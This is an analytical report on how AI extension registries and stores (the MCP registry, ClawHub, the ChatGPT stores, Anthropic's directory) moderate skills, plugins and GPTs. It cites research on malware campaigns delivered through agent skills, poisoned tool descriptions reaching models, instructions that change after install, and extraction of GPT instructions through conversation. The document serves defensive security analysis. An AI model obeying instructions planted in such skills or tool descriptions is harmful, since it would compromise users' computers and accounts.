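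The MCP registry can do much less than a company-run store. Its maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove an entry by setting its status to "deleted", which leaves it readable. Aggregators can then choose whether to drop the server. Someone who finds a malicious server has to report it to both the registry and the catalogue that holds the package.

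ClawHub's written policies give its operators stronger powers. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, they can hide listings, hold a publisher's future releases for review and ban accounts. A daily check for abusive publishers can trigger a warning and, if the problem continues past the deadline, an automatic penalty. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* prohibits flooding the registry with near-identical skills and inflating download counts. Those rules fit ClawHavoc closely, since one account published 354 malicious skills in a day.

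But OpenClaw installs a skill by downloading an archive and unpacking it into a folder on the user's computer, so blocking further downloads does not remove copies already installed. Deleting the skill may not be enough either. Unit 42 found that some fake automatic updaters had set up a scheduled task that kept the attacker's connection alive after the skill was gone.

Neither ClawHub nor the MCP registry takes responsibility for security flaws in an extension's own code. OpenClaw tells people to report such flaws to the publisher or the source repository, and the MCP maintainers say they won't remove vulnerable servers.

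### What review achieved in earlier stores

A direct way to test a review process is to submit extensions that break the rules. *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020) did this with voice apps for Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant, and found that rule-breaking apps passed review. The studies of ChatGPT's stores examined only extensions that were already listed, so they can't show how many bad submissions OpenAI rejected.

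In *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem*, Yan, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied the 1,038 plugins in OpenAI's first store. They followed the store from November 2023, when it had stopped accepting new plugins, until it closed the next April. To learn what data ChatGPT and plugins exchanged, they built a plugin and recorded its traffic.

| Problem | Plugins | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Could leak developer credentials | 368 | 35% |
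| Links to legal documents didn't open | 271 | 26% |
| Broken access control | 173 | 17% |
| Users and ChatGPT received inconsistent data | 69 | 7% |

Broken access control means a server doesn't properly check whether a caller is allowed to do what the caller requests. Like the leaked credentials, this makes a plugin vulnerable rather than malicious. The figure of 368 is broad because Yan and colleagues count the address of a plugin's programming interface as a credential, alongside access keys and login tokens, although an exposed key is usually far more serious than an exposed address.

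The dead links are weak evidence about the original review, since some may have worked when OpenAI approved the plugins. But they show that nobody was enforcing the requirement by the end, even though a simple program can check a link.

The GPT Store had a similar problem. OpenAI required a privacy policy link but didn't enforce any review of what it led to. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) examined 109 outside domains that custom GPTs used and found accessible privacy policies for 92. One GPT linked to a placeholder address.

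For *GPTracker* (2025), Shen, Shen and colleagues collected 755,297 GPTs over eight months. Using a language model's scores and human review, they identified 2,051 that broke OpenAI's usage rules in ten forbidden areas, or 0.27%. Wang and colleagues confirmed the same share of skills as malicious, but the two figures measure different things, because a GPT can break OpenAI's rules by helping its user harm somebody else. The true share of misused GPTs is also probably higher, because the researchers recorded only 28,464 conversations and so can't have tried most of the GPTs.

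A broader study, *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2024), followed 786,036 apps, most of them custom GPTs, in six stores for five months. Of the 5,462 apps that disappeared in that time, only 132 (2.4%) were probably removed for breaking a store's rules, including a GPT that gave medical advice. Over the same period, the researchers found 15,996 apps that produced harmful content such as hate speech. They may have defined harmful content more broadly than the stores did, but the gap is large enough to suggest that enforcement was weak.

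All these results concern either OpenAI's plugin store, which closed in April 2024, or custom GPTs, which OpenAI is retiring. Their successor began as an app directory, which opened to submissions on December 17, 2025 (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). The current rules on identity, tool definitions and daily scans address several of the old failures, but none of the studies above tests whether they work.

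### The case for central control

OpenAI describes its plugin ecosystem as "built on trust" and says people come to ChatGPT expecting extensions to be safe, useful and respectful of their privacy. Anthropic gives safety, security and compatibility as its reasons for reviewing submissions, and says it continues to review software after listing it. On this view, users can't judge each extension themselves, so the company offering the extensions should set a minimum standard and remove any that don't meet it. OpenAI reserves the right to remove any plugin at any time, for any reason and without notice.

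Central control could also give harmed users somebody to hold responsible, but the companies' terms provide limited support for this. Under Anthropic's directory terms, developers promise that their software is lawful and follows Anthropic's policy. This may help Anthropic act against a dishonest developer, but the promise is made to Anthropic, not to users. Anthropic also tells users that it doesn't control how an outside connector handles their data, and OpenAI says much the same about services connected to custom GPTs. Verified identities at least make it easier to find the developer.

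### The case for openness

The MCP registry's maintainers say they believe in "keeping the registry open and pushing moderation to subregistries", meaning other catalogues that build on theirs. Different catalogues can then apply different standards to the same entries, and no single company decides what everyone may use. Vercel emphasises transparency and publishes each skill's audit results and the site's code.

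OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude extensions for reasons unrelated to security, so the concern about a single company's decisions has some basis. OpenAI says that plugins should do something ChatGPT and Codex can't already do, which could shut out a better version of a built-in feature. It also bans sales of digital products. Anthropic doesn't accept most tools that generate images, video or audio with AI. Developers can appeal OpenAI's decisions, but the appeal goes to OpenAI itself. The MCP registry, by contrast, keeps servers that duplicate others.

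Openness also lets outsiders look for attacks. Koi disclosed ClawHavoc one day after the largest wave of uploads, and Guo and colleagues could later use deleted skills from public repositories in MalSkillBench.

### What the malware and the missing data show

The largest malware campaigns have hit catalogues where almost anyone can publish and the code runs on the user's computer. This seems to be only limited evidence for central control, because publishing was also fairly open in the GPT Store, which a company ran. The store held more than three million GPTs, and people could make one without programming. Researchers found broad data collection and many rule violations there, but no malware campaign comparable to ClawHavoc.

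The most likely reason is that a custom GPT doesn't install code on the user's computer. Evidence from browser extensions also suggests that where the code runs matters more than who owns the store. Google gave Urban VPN Proxy a "Featured" badge, yet the extension could copy people's chats once it was running in their browsers.

This explanation has gaps. A malicious GPT could still have told its users to install a "required" program, as the ClawHavoc skills did. OpenClaw's users may also have been better targets, because many connected their agents to valuable accounts. Researchers could also see far less of the GPT Store than of ClawHub.

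Hou and colleagues obtained the instructions of only 22,961 of the 663,119 GPTs they collected, or 3.5%. OpenAI didn't publish the instructions, so the team had to extract them through conversations, under a limit on how many messages it could send. The team obtained 73% of the instructions on FlowGPT, where developers can choose to publish them. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, could download the skills they studied.

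The team reports 15,146 apps with misleading descriptions, about 2% of all the apps. But it describes the problem as a mismatch between an app's description and its instructions, and it had instructions for only 57,317 apps. If the check needed both texts, about 26% of the apps that could be checked had misleading descriptions. Neither percentage is for the GPT Store alone, since more than two fifths of the instructions came from FlowGPT.

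A low number of known attacks in a closed store is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same number in an open registry. In March 2024, users couldn't warn one another through the GPT Store either, because it had no user reviews or ratings (Su, Zhao and colleagues, *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, 2024).

Open registries have the opposite weakness, because outsiders can find an attack but can't stop it. On ClawHub, some ClawHavoc packages were still available days after Koi's report, and the omnicogg skill weeks after JFrog's. Company-run stores, which can remove extensions, could also allow outside inspection by giving researchers access to tool definitions and removal records. Researchers still couldn't inspect code that runs on remote servers, because the store doesn't have it.

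### Who should validate an extension?

Each party can give a reason why someone else should do the checking. The MCP specification states that a protocol can't enforce consent, so hosts have to. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported that poisoned tool descriptions reached models unchecked, the maintainers of MCP's software kit likewise answered that hosts should review tool calls.

The registry's maintainers rely on the package catalogues that supply it and the marketplaces that copy it to check servers for malicious content. They don't intend hosts to use the registry directly. This can work for a server distributed through npm, although package scanners are poor at detecting harmful instructions. A remote server may have no package, which leaves only the marketplaces to check it. If a host's developers read the registry directly anyway, the user may get a server that nobody has scanned.

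Anthropic and OpenAI screen what they list, but both tell users to connect only to services they trust. The operators of the open catalogues ask more of users. OpenClaw advises people to install "only content you understand and trust", and Vercel encourages them to read a skill's SKILL.md file before installing it.

Reading the file is reasonable advice for a programmer installing a short skill, and it might have exposed the suspicious set-up steps in ClawHavoc. It would have helped much less against TrojanPony, whose malware was in a program library, or against brand-landingpage, whose instructions pointed to a harmless page when people installed it. Users of a remote server, who have the most to lose and usually the least information, can't read its code at all.

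The registry, the store and the host each have some of the information and some of the power to act. A registry can confirm who published an entry, and a store can test the tools and keep a record of their definitions. But only the host is present every time an extension runs, so only it can compare a tool with its approved version and block a particular transfer of data. This supports the MCP maintainers' view that hosts must do much of the checking, but registries and stores still have responsibilities. A host can't tell that a new publisher is an impostor if the registry never checked, or compare a tool with a reviewed definition if nobody saved one.
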